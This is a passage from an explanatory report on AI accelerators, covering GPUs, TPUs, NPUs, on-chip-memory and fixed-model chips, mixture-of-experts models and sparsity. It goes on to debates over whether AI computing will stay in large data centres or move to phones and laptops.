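# How varied AI chips and smaller models affect demand for large data centres

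## AI chips, model size and centralised compute: the background

Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants all depend on simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, repeated an enormous number of times. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does this arithmetic faster or with less energy than a general-purpose one. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which began as chips for computer games. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and many phones and laptops contain a small type called an NPU (neural processing unit). In this field, "compute" means the processing power these chips supply. Most of the compute behind well-known AI products is in data centres, in clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that a few organisations own or rent.

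More kinds of chip can now run AI, and small models, which fit on one consumer machine, can do work that recently needed very large ones. Whether these changes reduce the need for big clusters is disputed. The answer matters for which companies hold market power, and for laws and export controls based on computing power.

### Training and inference

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce each new token, the chip multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the parameters and adds up the results.

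Training sets a model's parameters. The developer starts with random values, runs the model on trillions of tokens of text to predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly after every step to improve its predictions. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers, with the parameters fixed. A developer trains a model once, perhaps with later rounds of refinement, but pays for inference every time somebody uses it.

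The amount of computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal ("floating-point") numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that training took 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, almost 10,000 times as much. The largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware and models. Epoch estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

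As a rule of thumb, inference takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because it also involves working out how to change each parameter, which takes roughly twice as many operations as the prediction. So training a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

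An answer of 1,000 tokens, about 750 words, takes the 8-billion-parameter model 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token needs 4 × 10¹⁴, or 25 times as many. This arithmetic is behind the claim that small models save compute, but it is only approximate. The model must also process the tokens in the user's question, and relating each new token to a long earlier text adds work that the rule does not cover. The factor of 25 also assumes answers of equal length, so a small model that needed 25 times as many tokens to reach a good answer would save no compute.

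### Why the work gathers in clusters

Training is centralised mostly because the job is so large. Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022 that became the standard yardstick for AI chips, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need around 8,000 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about a month. Real runs fall well short of peak speed. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest systems had passed 100,000 chips by early 2025, with hardware that cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from better chips.

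Those chips have to work together. Usually each one processes a share of the text, and then all of them must combine their proposed adjustments before the next step begins. Developers also split a big model across many chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times a second. A slow link leaves expensive hardware idle, so the cables and switches matter nearly as much as the processors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for counting chips, networking accounts for 15–20% of Nvidia's recent data-centre revenue, and customers most often buy its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, in racks that join 72 GPUs.

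A single answer needs far fewer chips than that. Inference tends to run in data centres because models need a lot of memory and many users can share the same chips. The memory a model takes depends partly on its numerical precision, which is the number of bits (ones and zeroes) used to store each number. An ordinary 32-bit number uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the position of the decimal point and 23 for the digits. Using fewer bits makes numbers coarser, but AI models tolerate this well. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and that each halving roughly doubles the speed of a chip that supports it. It also halves the memory that the parameters occupy. Epoch sees little or no room to shrink the formats further, so future savings will have to come mostly from elsewhere.

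At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 8 gigabytes, which fits in a decent laptop's memory. At 4 bits it takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good phone. A 200-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes at 8 bits. The H100 holds 80 gigabytes and its successor, the H200, holds 141, so the larger model needs three H100s or two H200s just to store its parameters, with a fast connection between the chips.

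Sharing a chip among many users makes better use of its arithmetic units. To produce one token for one person, the chip has to read every parameter it uses from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading 8 gigabytes of parameters takes about 2.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that token takes about 8 microseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time. If 100 people send requests at once, the chip can read the parameters once and use them for all 100, which is called batching. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* reports that operators get the most tokens out of each GPU by serving many clients together, though this reduces the speed for each client. A phone has one user and usually handles one request at a time, so it can rarely use batching.

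### Total and active parameters

The examples so far have assumed that a model uses all its parameters for every token. Most older language models did, but many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The "size" of such a model can therefore mean either its total number of parameters or the number it uses per token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers divide many of the layers into separate blocks called "experts". A small component, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the chip runs only the few with the highest scores. The name is a little misleading, because each expert's role emerges during training and nobody assigns it a subject. Active parameters are those used to process a given token. Total parameters are all the parameters in the model, including those in experts the chip doesn't run for that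 token.

The rule of 2 operations per parameter per token applies only to the active parameters. Memory use depends on the total, because the next token may go to any of the experts, and fetching them from slow storage each time would slow the model severely. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active. A 1,000-token answer takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, the same as for the 8-billion-parameter model above, but the model fills 200 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline about a model that "uses only 8 billion parameters" whether it fits on a laptop.

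Such a model also suits a data centre well. On a personal machine, nearly all of that memory would hold experts that the current token does not use. A data centre serves thousands of users at once, so their tokens spread over all the experts and most of the memory is in use.

### How much AI compute there is

Chips differ so much in speed that a count of units means little, so analysts usually convert the count to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

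On this measure, the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This total follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates Google's holdings at around 5 million, or about 25% of the world's stock. The leading designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips by then, but the match is a coincidence because weaker chips count for less than one H100 and newer ones for more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The difference is small given that most of Epoch's individual estimates have 90% intervals spanning a factor of about two.

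Estimates of how fast AI computing power is growing are more certain than estimates of the total. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but is still very fast. The combined computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so any fixed total is soon out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which gets Google's TPUs manufactured, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, a tenth of the world's stock nine months earlier.

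Much of this hardware is in a fairly small number of places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page describes a database of 86 large sites that hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since xAI's Colossus 1 data centre opened in 2024.

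H100-equivalents are a rough measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that they ignore a chip's memory capacity, memory speed and software quality, which can matter considerably for inference. Epoch has therefore built a second index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in "agentic" work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the test case is a model with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process per request. By this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same year in which peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, mainly because Nvidia's newer chips have more and faster memory and better links. These figures call for some caution because they are calculated from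 specifications. When Epoch checked them against a real model, Kimi K3, a chip of Nvidia's latest generation reached about half the predicted throughput. Still, a count in FLOP/s probably understates how quickly data centres' capacity to serve long tasks is growing.

Epoch's exclusions matter more for the question of where AI work happens. It tracks dedicated AI accelerators from a handful of large designers. It excludes Nvidia's gaming GPUs, although some people who work on AI use them. It also excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and the processors in phones and laptops, including NPUs. Epoch counts chips on delivery, which may be some time before anyone switches them on, and does not subtract retired ones.

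So the 20 million figure counts almost only centralised compute. If a large share of everyday AI use moved onto phones next year, the figure would not show it directly. The shift might appear only as slower sales of data-centre chips, which could have many other causes. Growth in the figure also doesn't prove that devices are doing little of the work.

### How much compute, and where

How much compute a task needs is a separate question from where that compute is located, though the two are often confused in arguments about small models. The number of operations depends on the number of active parameters and tokens. The location depends on whether the whole model fits in a device's memory, how many users can share a chip, what the operator wants to charge for, and whether the user's data may leave the building.

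A company that runs a customer-service assistant on a 200-billion-parameter model in a data centre might find that an 8-billion-parameter model answers its customers just as well. Switching would cut the compute for each 1,000-token answer by 96%, from 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to 1.6 × 10¹³. The smaller model could run on the customers' laptops, but the company might keep it in the data centre, where one chip can serve many customers at once and engineers can update the model overnight. All of the remaining compute would then still be centralised.

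## How specialised AI chips save time and energy

A given model needs about the same number of operations per token on any chip. Specialised chips reduce the time and energy per operation, mostly by cutting the traffic between memory and the arithmetic units. Some of these designs suit phones, while others are practical only in large data centres.

### Why moving numbers costs more than multiplying them

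Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, in this case the weights of one layer. Suppose a layer receives the numbers 2, 5 and 1, and the first column of its weight matrix holds 4, −1 and 3. The chip multiplies each input by the matching weight and adds the results to get the layer's first output: (2 × 4) + (5 × −1) + (1 × 3) = 6. It then does the same with the same inputs and each remaining column to get the other outputs. Real layers have thousands of rows and columns but use the same step throughout, so a designer can build a circuit that does very little except multiply and add to a running total.

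A multiplier circuit uses much less energy when it works with fewer bits, because its number of logic gates grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) lists energy figures for chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which includes Nvidia's A100. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 1,480 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), about 21 times the 70 femtojoules needed for two 8-bit ones.

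Reading a model's weights from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with them. An 8-bit multiplication plus a 32-bit addition for the running total takes about 100 femtojoules. Data-centre GPUs keep their weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Reading 64 bits from HBM takes 350,000 femtojoules. Those 64 bits hold eight 8-bit weights, so fetching each one takes about 44,000 femtojoules, some 440 times as much as the arithmetic. The ratio is about 1,600 for the ordinary DDR memory in PCs and servers, and about 9 for a small memory on the processor chip itself.

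For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, at 8 bits per parameter, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.0008 joules. Fetching the weights once takes 0.35 joules from HBM and 1.3 joules from DDR. A working chip also spends energy on leakage, its clock and its links to other chips, so these figures understate the total, but they show that a designer can save the most energy on fetching weights.

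The gap between the energy needed for arithmetic and for reading memory has widened over time. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) compares published figures for the older 45-nanometre generation of chips with figures for the 7-nanometre generation. The energy for arithmetic fell about threefold, while a read from DDR memory still took 1,300 picojoules. Lee works for SK Hynix, a memory maker with an interest in the subject, but the measurements come from other groups. The gap in speed has widened too. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold.

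A designer can respond by using each weight many times once the chip has fetched it, or by storing the weights closer to the arithmetic circuits. The possible reuse depends on the stage of the work. In the first stage, called prefill, the chip can process all the tokens in a user's question together, so one read of the weights serves hundreds or thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed usually limits this stage. In the next stage, called decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, each read of the weights serves only one token, so memory speed limits decode unless the operator batches requests.

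### Grids of multipliers

An ordinary processor spends much of its energy on work other than arithmetic. For each multiplication, it decodes an instruction, reads two numbers from small local stores called registers and writes the result back. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Jouppi (2025) identifies this overhead as the main use of energy when a general-purpose processor multiplies matrices. To reduce it, TPUs use a "systolic array", a design from the 1970s that most computer architects had forgotten.

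The array is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each with a multiplier and an adder. The chip first loads one weight into every cell. Input numbers then enter from one side and move one cell across at each clock tick. As an input passes, the cell multiplies it by the stored weight, adds the product to a running total from the cell above, and passes the new total to the cell below. Finished sums come out at the bottom edge. When the grid is full, it performs 65,536 multiplications and as many additions at every tick. The chip reads each input once and uses it 256 times, and no cell has to fetch an instruction or write an intermediate result to memory. According to Jouppi, the design reuses fetched data more than 100-fold and cuts overhead energy per operation more than 10-fold, compared with general-purpose processors. These are Google's own figures.

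The advantage over GPUs is smaller because Nvidia has built matrix circuits into its GPUs too. Lemieux and Overton write that Nvidia added "tensor cores", which multiply 4-by-4 blocks of numbers, to its Volta generation in 2017 and raised matrix speed eightfold. Amazon's Trainium, Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips also combine matrix circuits with HBM.

A grid of multipliers does little to reduce the time and energy spent fetching weights from memory. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists Google's TPU v7 as performing 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reading 7.37 terabytes a second from its HBM. It therefore needs about 630 operations for every byte it reads to keep its multipliers busy, while the H100 needs about 590. Answering one user takes only 2 operations per byte, so a TPU with a single user would be about as idle as a GPU. Google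 designed the v7 for training and for serving many users at once, and links up to 9,216 of the chips into one system.

Specialised chips are less flexible than general-purpose ones. The first TPU, which Google started developing in 2013, could only run models that had already been trained. Google had to add more general circuits and a wider number format before the second generation could train them. A fixed-size grid also leaves cells unused when a matrix does not fill it. For example, a matrix 100 columns wide leaves 156 columns of a 256-column grid idle.

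These chips' peak speeds are a poor guide to how fast they run real programs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that TPUs sustain about 90% of their peak speed on language models, against 70–80% for GPUs. The task matters at least as much as the type of chip. Patel and Singh's survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an H100 reaches 80–90% of its peak on well-tuned matrix multiplication but only about 35% with FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for the step that relates tokens to one another. Speed also depends on software. In independent tests cited in the survey, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against an advertised 1,307, and was slower than an H100, which has a lower advertised speed.

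*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few independent comparisons across chip families. Researchers from Harvard and Meta tested eight types of hardware, including Google's older TPU v5e. They rated the software for the TPU and Intel's Gaudi as the most mature outside conventional GPUs. In their calculations for a 70-billion-parameter model, the TPU was among the best performers when many requests ran together, which fits its design.

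### NPUs in phones and laptops

An NPU applies the same principle on a much smaller scale, usually with a modest grid of multipliers and low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) calculates that a circuit that multiplies pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products needs at least 53% more gates for a common decimal format than for integers. Integers therefore suit devices with a small battery and no fan.

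The biggest weakness of NPUs is that they share the device's main memory with everything else. Ma and Patterson rule out HBM for mobile devices. In their comparison, one stack of the newest HBM delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second and draws 40 watts, while a 16-gigabyte module of the low-power memory common in phones and laptops delivers 51 gigabytes a second and draws 3 watts.

Microsoft requires an NPU capable of at least 40 trillion operations a second in the laptops it certifies as Copilot+ PCs. The 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion operations per token, so in principle the NPU could do the arithmetic for 2,500 tokens a second. But in a laptop with two of those memory modules, which together deliver 102 gigabytes a second, memory sets a much lower limit. At 4 bits per parameter the model takes up 4 gigabytes, and reading it once takes 39 milliseconds. The laptop can then write at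 most about 25 tokens a second, and the NPU is busy for about 1% of the time. An NPU twice as fast would make almost no difference to that speed.

Arithmetic speed matters more when the device reads a long question. Processing 1,000 tokens of input takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.4 seconds on such an NPU at its peak. The NPU also suits speech recognition and background blur in video calls, because their models are small and can reuse weights many times. It handles these steady jobs at low power and leaves the main processor free. Phones run small language models too. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mentions Google's Gemini Nano, which has versions with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters.

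There is little independent evidence on how much energy device chips use. Golden and colleagues point out that earlier work on them has relied on rough estimates such as a chip's rated maximum power, which can differ considerably from the power it draws in use. The requirement of 40 trillion operations is also a peak rate, and does not show how long a thin laptop can sustain it without overheating.

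Chip designs for devices can also be adapted for data centres. Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, has developed its NPU design into a data-centre card, the AI200, with 768 gigabytes of low-power memory. That is nearly ten times the H100's capacity, but the memory is slower. Qualcomm is betting that many operators need enough memory for large models more than they need fast memory.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

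Another approach is to use memory on the chip itself, which avoids most of the data movement to and from outside memory. Processors have always had some of this fast memory, called SRAM. It takes up a lot of space because each bit needs six transistors, according to *More than MACs* (2025). HBM and DDR are types of DRAM, which is slower but fits more bits into the same space. In Lemieux and Overton's figures, reading from a small on-chip memory takes about a fiftieth of the energy of reading from HBM.

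Groq, an American chip company, built its processor entirely around SRAM. Each chip holds only about 230 megabytes but can read it at about 80 terabytes a second, 24 times the speed of an H100's HBM. Its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, schedules every movement of data in advance, so the chip needs little circuitry to manage traffic. The drawback is that each chip holds so little that a large model needs many of them. According to Patel and Singh, serving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 576 Groq chips in nine racks. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone would fit on one H100. The Groq system gives each user around 300 tokens a second, roughly ten times the speed of an H100.

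Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 square millimetres, against 814 for the H100, and holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a combined read speed of 21,000 terabytes a second. The 8-billion-parameter model fits easily on one wafer, but a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes and would need four.

Golden and colleagues measured the time per token for Llama 3.1 8B with few simultaneous requests. The Cerebras system was about 4.4 times as fast as an H100, and Groq was about 3.3 times as fast. These gains are much smaller than the 6,000-fold difference in memory read speed between the Cerebras wafer and an H100, probably because other delays, such as passing results from layer to layer, limit speed once memory is no longer the bottleneck. The Groq figure is less certain because the group had to measure it through Groq's online service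 and could not observe the hardware behind it.

Whether these designs save energy depends on how busy they are. An idle H100 draws about 20% of its rated maximum power, while Golden and colleagues found that an idle Cerebras system draws about 80%. They calculate that the Cerebras system matches a cluster of 32 H100s in energy per token only if it works at least 34% of the time. An office assistant that nobody uses at night might well fall below that. In their model of the 70-billion-parameter Llama with very long inputs, Cerebras offered the best trade-off between speed and energy for small batches, but GPUs and TPUs offered a better one as batches grew. Groq was among the best designs only when they left out the time its many chips spend exchanging data.

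The group also reports that moving a byte across the Cerebras wafer takes tens of thousands of times less energy than moving it between H100s. A large saving is plausible, since the data never leaves the wafer. But the ratio needs checking, because the paper's formula divides power by time, and energy is power multiplied by time.

Software was the other obstacle. PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building AI models, has more than 3,000 built-in operations, but Groq's hardware supported only a few hundred. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, and even then only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand would work. This is a problem for researchers who want to try new kinds of models, but not for customers who rent the finished service.

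Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, a rival in this market, argue that language models became too large for on-chip memory alone, since Groq and Cerebras both later had to add external DRAM. SambaNova, another chip company, designed its SN40L from the start to combine on-chip memory, HBM and ordinary DRAM, and reportedly serves a 70-billion-parameter model with 16 of these chips. Demand for fast answers is nonetheless strong enough that in January 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028. All of that capacity is data-centre hardware, so in this case a faster specialised chip adds to centralised compute.

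### Building one model into the circuit

The most extreme design builds a model's weights into the chip's wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them. This is possible because a finished model's weights never change. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) sets out a design for such a chip, intended for laptops. A general multiplier has to handle any two numbers, but a circuit for one fixed weight can be simpler. For example, multiplying by 0.375 is the same as adding a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. In binary, dividing by 4 or 8 only shifts the digits, which takes wires but no logic, so one adder of about 16 gates replaces a multiplier of about 250.

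Li never manufactured the chip, and the estimates vary widely. In an idealised calculation, a complete multiply-and-add unit shrinks 4.85-fold. A prototype on a reprogrammable chip achieved a 1.81-fold reduction, and Li's cautious estimate for a whole system, including space for wiring, is 1.62-fold. The paper's claim of 50 times less energy per operation than a GPU depends on the GPU using 160 picojoules to fetch an 8-bit weight from its HBM memory, nearly four times what Lemieux and Overton's table implies. With their figure, the advantage falls to about 21-fold, and batching would reduce it further.

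The fixed circuit can't do everything either. As a model writes, the system has to store intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache and compare each new token with them. This cache changes constantly, so in Li's design the laptop's ordinary processor handles it. Li expects the combination to draw 7–12 watts and produce 10–20 tokens a second, or 0.35–1.2 joules per token. Li compares those 7–12 watts with the 200–300 watts of a GPU and concludes that the system is 10–15 times as efficient. But an A100 GPU could read a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 bits up to 285 times a second, so at 250 watts it would need about 0.9 joules per token at best. On these numbers, most of the system's advantage disappears unless something faster than the laptop's main processor handles the cache.

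These chips lose all flexibility, since a new model requires a new chip. Size is also a problem. Li estimates that a 1.1-billion-parameter model would fill a 520-square-millimetre chip made with an older, cheaper process, and that a 7-billion-parameter model would need eight chips totalling 3,680 square millimetres. At that density, a 200-billion-parameter model would take more than twice the area of a Cerebras wafer. A newer process would reduce the area considerably but cost more per wafer.

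Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has made a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model built into it. The speeds it quotes are its own claims. Its first product is for servers, but a fixed-model chip could in principle serve a phone, toy or car that needs the same small model for years.

| Chip type | What it saves | What it gives up | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (Nvidia H100, AMD MI300X) | Time, through thousands of parallel multipliers and fast HBM | Some energy, because it must also run other kinds of program | Large data centres; smaller versions in PCs |
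| TPU and similar custom chips (Trainium, Maia) | Instruction and register energy, through reuse of data in a grid | Flexibility; efficiency when there are few users | Large data centres, for training and inference |
| NPU | Energy on small, steady tasks | Memory speed and size; high-precision arithmetic | Phones, laptops and other devices |
| On-chip-memory chip (Groq, Cerebras) | Waiting time and energy for reading weights | Memory size; software support; for Cerebras, low idle power | Data centres, for fast answers |
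| Fixed-model chip (Taalas, Li's design) | The fetching of weights altogether | The ability to change the model | Servers so far; proposed for laptops |

### Skipping zeros

Any of these designs can save more time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Zeros or unused parts that hardware can skip are called sparsity. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse on a large scale, because the chip skips whole blocks of weights. On a smaller scale, many individual weights in a trained model are close to zero, and developers can set them to exactly zero, a step called pruning, often with little effect on the answers.

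Nvidia's GPUs support 2:4 sparsity, a scheme in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. Suppose the four weights are 52, −3, 7 and −88, at 8 bits each. The developer keeps the two largest in size, 52 and −88, and sets the others to zero. The chip then stores only the two kept weights, each with a 2-bit label for its position among the four. The label is 00 for 52, which was first, and 11 for −88, which was fourth. Storage falls from 4 × 8 = 32 bits to (2 × 8) + (2 × 2) = 20 bits.

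If the four inputs are 2, 5, 1 and 3, the full calculation is (52 × 2) + (−3 × 5) + (7 × 1) + (−88 × 3) = −168. The sparse version uses the labels to pick out the first and fourth inputs and calculates (52 × 2) + (−88 × 3) = −160. This halves the number of multiplications but introduces a small error. Every group of four needs exactly two multiplications, so each multiplier gets the same amount of work and finishes on time. That regularity lets Nvidia advertise twice the peak speed.

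Real programs gain less than twofold, partly because of memory. With 8-bit weights, storage falls to 20/32 of its former size, so when reading weights limits the speed, the largest possible gain is 1.6-fold. The labels take up a larger share of storage at lower precision. With 4-bit weights, storage for each group of four falls from 16 bits to 12, which limits the gain to 1.33-fold. Pruning also does not shrink the key-value cache. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 8B has 16 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits, and that its cache would grow to 17.2 gigabytes with 128,000 tokens of text. The chip reads both for each new token, a total of 33.2 gigabytes. The 2-of-4 scheme cuts the weights to 9 gigabytes and the total to 26.2, a gain of about 1.27-fold.

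Other parts of a model may stay dense, so the chip performs every multiplication in them. The feed-forward layers, which pass each token separately through large matrices, account for about two-thirds of the operations. If a developer prunes only those layers, and arithmetic is the bottleneck, that two-thirds takes half as long and the rest takes as long as before. The total time falls to 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of the original, which is a 1.5-fold speedup.

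Loss of accuracy also limits the scheme. The rule keeps two weights in every group of four, even when three matter or one would be enough. Developers usually retrain the model afterwards to recover accuracy, which takes more compute. If accuracy is still too low, they may keep some layers dense or use lower precision instead.

Unstructured sparsity removes these constraints on the pattern, so the developer can drop the least important weights wherever they are, and the hardware skips the zeros. One way to store the result is as a list of 1-bit markers, showing whether each position still has a weight, followed by the remaining weights. A full set of 1,000 weights of 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits. Removing half of them reduces this to 1,000 + (500 × 8) = 5,000 bits, the same as the 2-of-4 scheme, and removing 90% reduces it to 1,800 bits. The same hardware may also be able to skip zeros among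 the inputs, which change with each request, so the developer cannot mark them in advance.

Timing makes zero weights hard to skip. If one multiplier has 60 non-zero weights to process and its neighbour has 40, the neighbour is idle for a third of the time. In a TPU-style grid, where every number has to arrive on a particular clock cycle, skipping some cells disrupts the timing for the rest. The designer has to add queues and circuits that match each weight with its input, and these take up chip area and use energy even when there are few zeros to skip. Patel and Singh find that general-purpose hardware exploits irregular patterns of zeros poorly, although these patterns offer larger savings in theory. Fixed-model chips largely avoid this problem. In Li's design, the engineer leaves out the circuit for each zero weight, which the paper estimates would remove 15–25% of the multipliers.

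Sparsity also inflates the speeds that vendors advertise. Nvidia's figure of 18–20 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for a Blackwell GPU assumes 2-of-4 sparsity, and the dense figure is about half that. Cerebras publishes a peak of 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second for sparse work but no dense equivalent. Researchers can also end up comparing sparse figures with dense ones. Golden and colleagues list the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second, double its dense 16-bit speed, beside a dense figure for Groq's chip. Calculations from these peak speeds make Groq's chip look only half as good against the H100 as they should. Regulators who set limits in operations per second have to decide whether they mean sparse or dense speeds.

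## Three views of where AI computing will happen

NPUs bring AI to phones and laptops, while TPUs and wafer-sized chips make sense only in data centres, so the hardware alone doesn't show where most AI work will happen. Forecasts fall into three rough groups, though few people hold any of these views in a pure form. The dispersal view is that much of the work will leave large data centres for devices and small clusters. The growth view is that cheaper AI will raise total use so much that the world needs more large data centres. The concentration view is that chips will diversify while a few companies own more of the compute.

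### Dispersal: from mainframes to personal computers

In the 1960s computers were so expensive that organisations had to share them. Users sat at terminals with little computing power of their own, connected to a room-sized mainframe that switched rapidly among them. This arrangement was called time-sharing. Personal computers (PCs) later took over much of this work, although mainframes were still more powerful.

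Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at Stanford University, think in *Intelligence per Watt* that AI could move from data centres to personal devices, much as computing moved from mainframes to PCs. They note that computing performance per watt doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2009, a gain of about four trillion times. In their account, people moved to PCs once a machine running on a personal computer's power supply could meet their needs, whether or not it outperformed a mainframe. By analogy, a small model only has to answer the questions people actually ask, on a machine they can own, even if it doesn't match the best model in a data centre.

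They see signs that this point is near. Models with up to 20 billion active parameters are now competitive with much larger ones on many tests and, by the group's own measurements, can handle most single questions. Computers with chips such as Apple's M4 Max can run these models at conversational speed, and programmers are writing open-source assistants that work entirely on the owner's machine. But the 20-billion limit counts only active parameters, so it includes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion in total, which takes up about 60 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Most laptops have far less memory than that.

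Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, uses the same comparison to explain why the shift has not happened. In his talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, which Wang (2025) dates to 17 June 2025 in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, he compares AI now to computing in the 1960s. Compute is expensive, so it stays in the cloud, and users share it through batching much as they once shared mainframes. The personal computing revolution "hasn't happened yet because it's just not economical", he said. He mentioned Apple's small Mac mini desktops as an early sign of change, since memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed when a machine serves one person. A large shift to devices probably requires personal machines that are both good enough, which is the main question for Saad-Falcon and colleagues, and cheap enough, which is Karpathy's concern.

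The boldest forecast comes from Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity. Mukesh (2026), in *'The Biggest Threat Is...'*, reported on 5 January 2026 that Srinivas thought the rush to build multi-billion-dollar data centres could prove a mistake if AI moved decisively onto devices. He said the greatest danger to data centres would come "if the intelligence can be packed locally on a chip running on the device". Particle.news' *Perplexity CEO Says On-Device AI Is the Biggest Threat to Data Centers* includes that remark and reports his acknowledgement that no company had yet released a local model capable enough to replace those on servers.

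Open's *Why Data Centres May Become Obsolete* gives privacy, speed and customisation as his reasons. A model on a phone can process its owner's messages without sending them anywhere. It responds without network delays or waiting in a provider's queue, and it can adapt to one person's habits. Cloud providers also usually charge developers by the token, whereas someone who already owns a suitable laptop pays only for the electricity to run a model.

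Other supporters have less personal machines in mind. Capital Business' *Honey, I shrunk the data centres* (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the British open-technology body OpenUK, who expects phones, set-top boxes and home routers to take over much of the processing. She also wants to turn empty shops into small data centres. Mark Bjornsgaard, whose company used a computer the size of a washing machine to help heat a public swimming pool in Devon, would put a small data centre in every public building and link them when a job needs more computing power. Sasha Luccioni, of the AI company Hugging Face, says businesses are already choosing smaller models that suit their work and run locally. Brock would not put a date on her forecast. Jonathan Evans, who runs a data-centre consultancy, said powerful AI on local devices was a long-term question of "if and when". So far only premium phones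 and laptops have the hardware to run AI locally.

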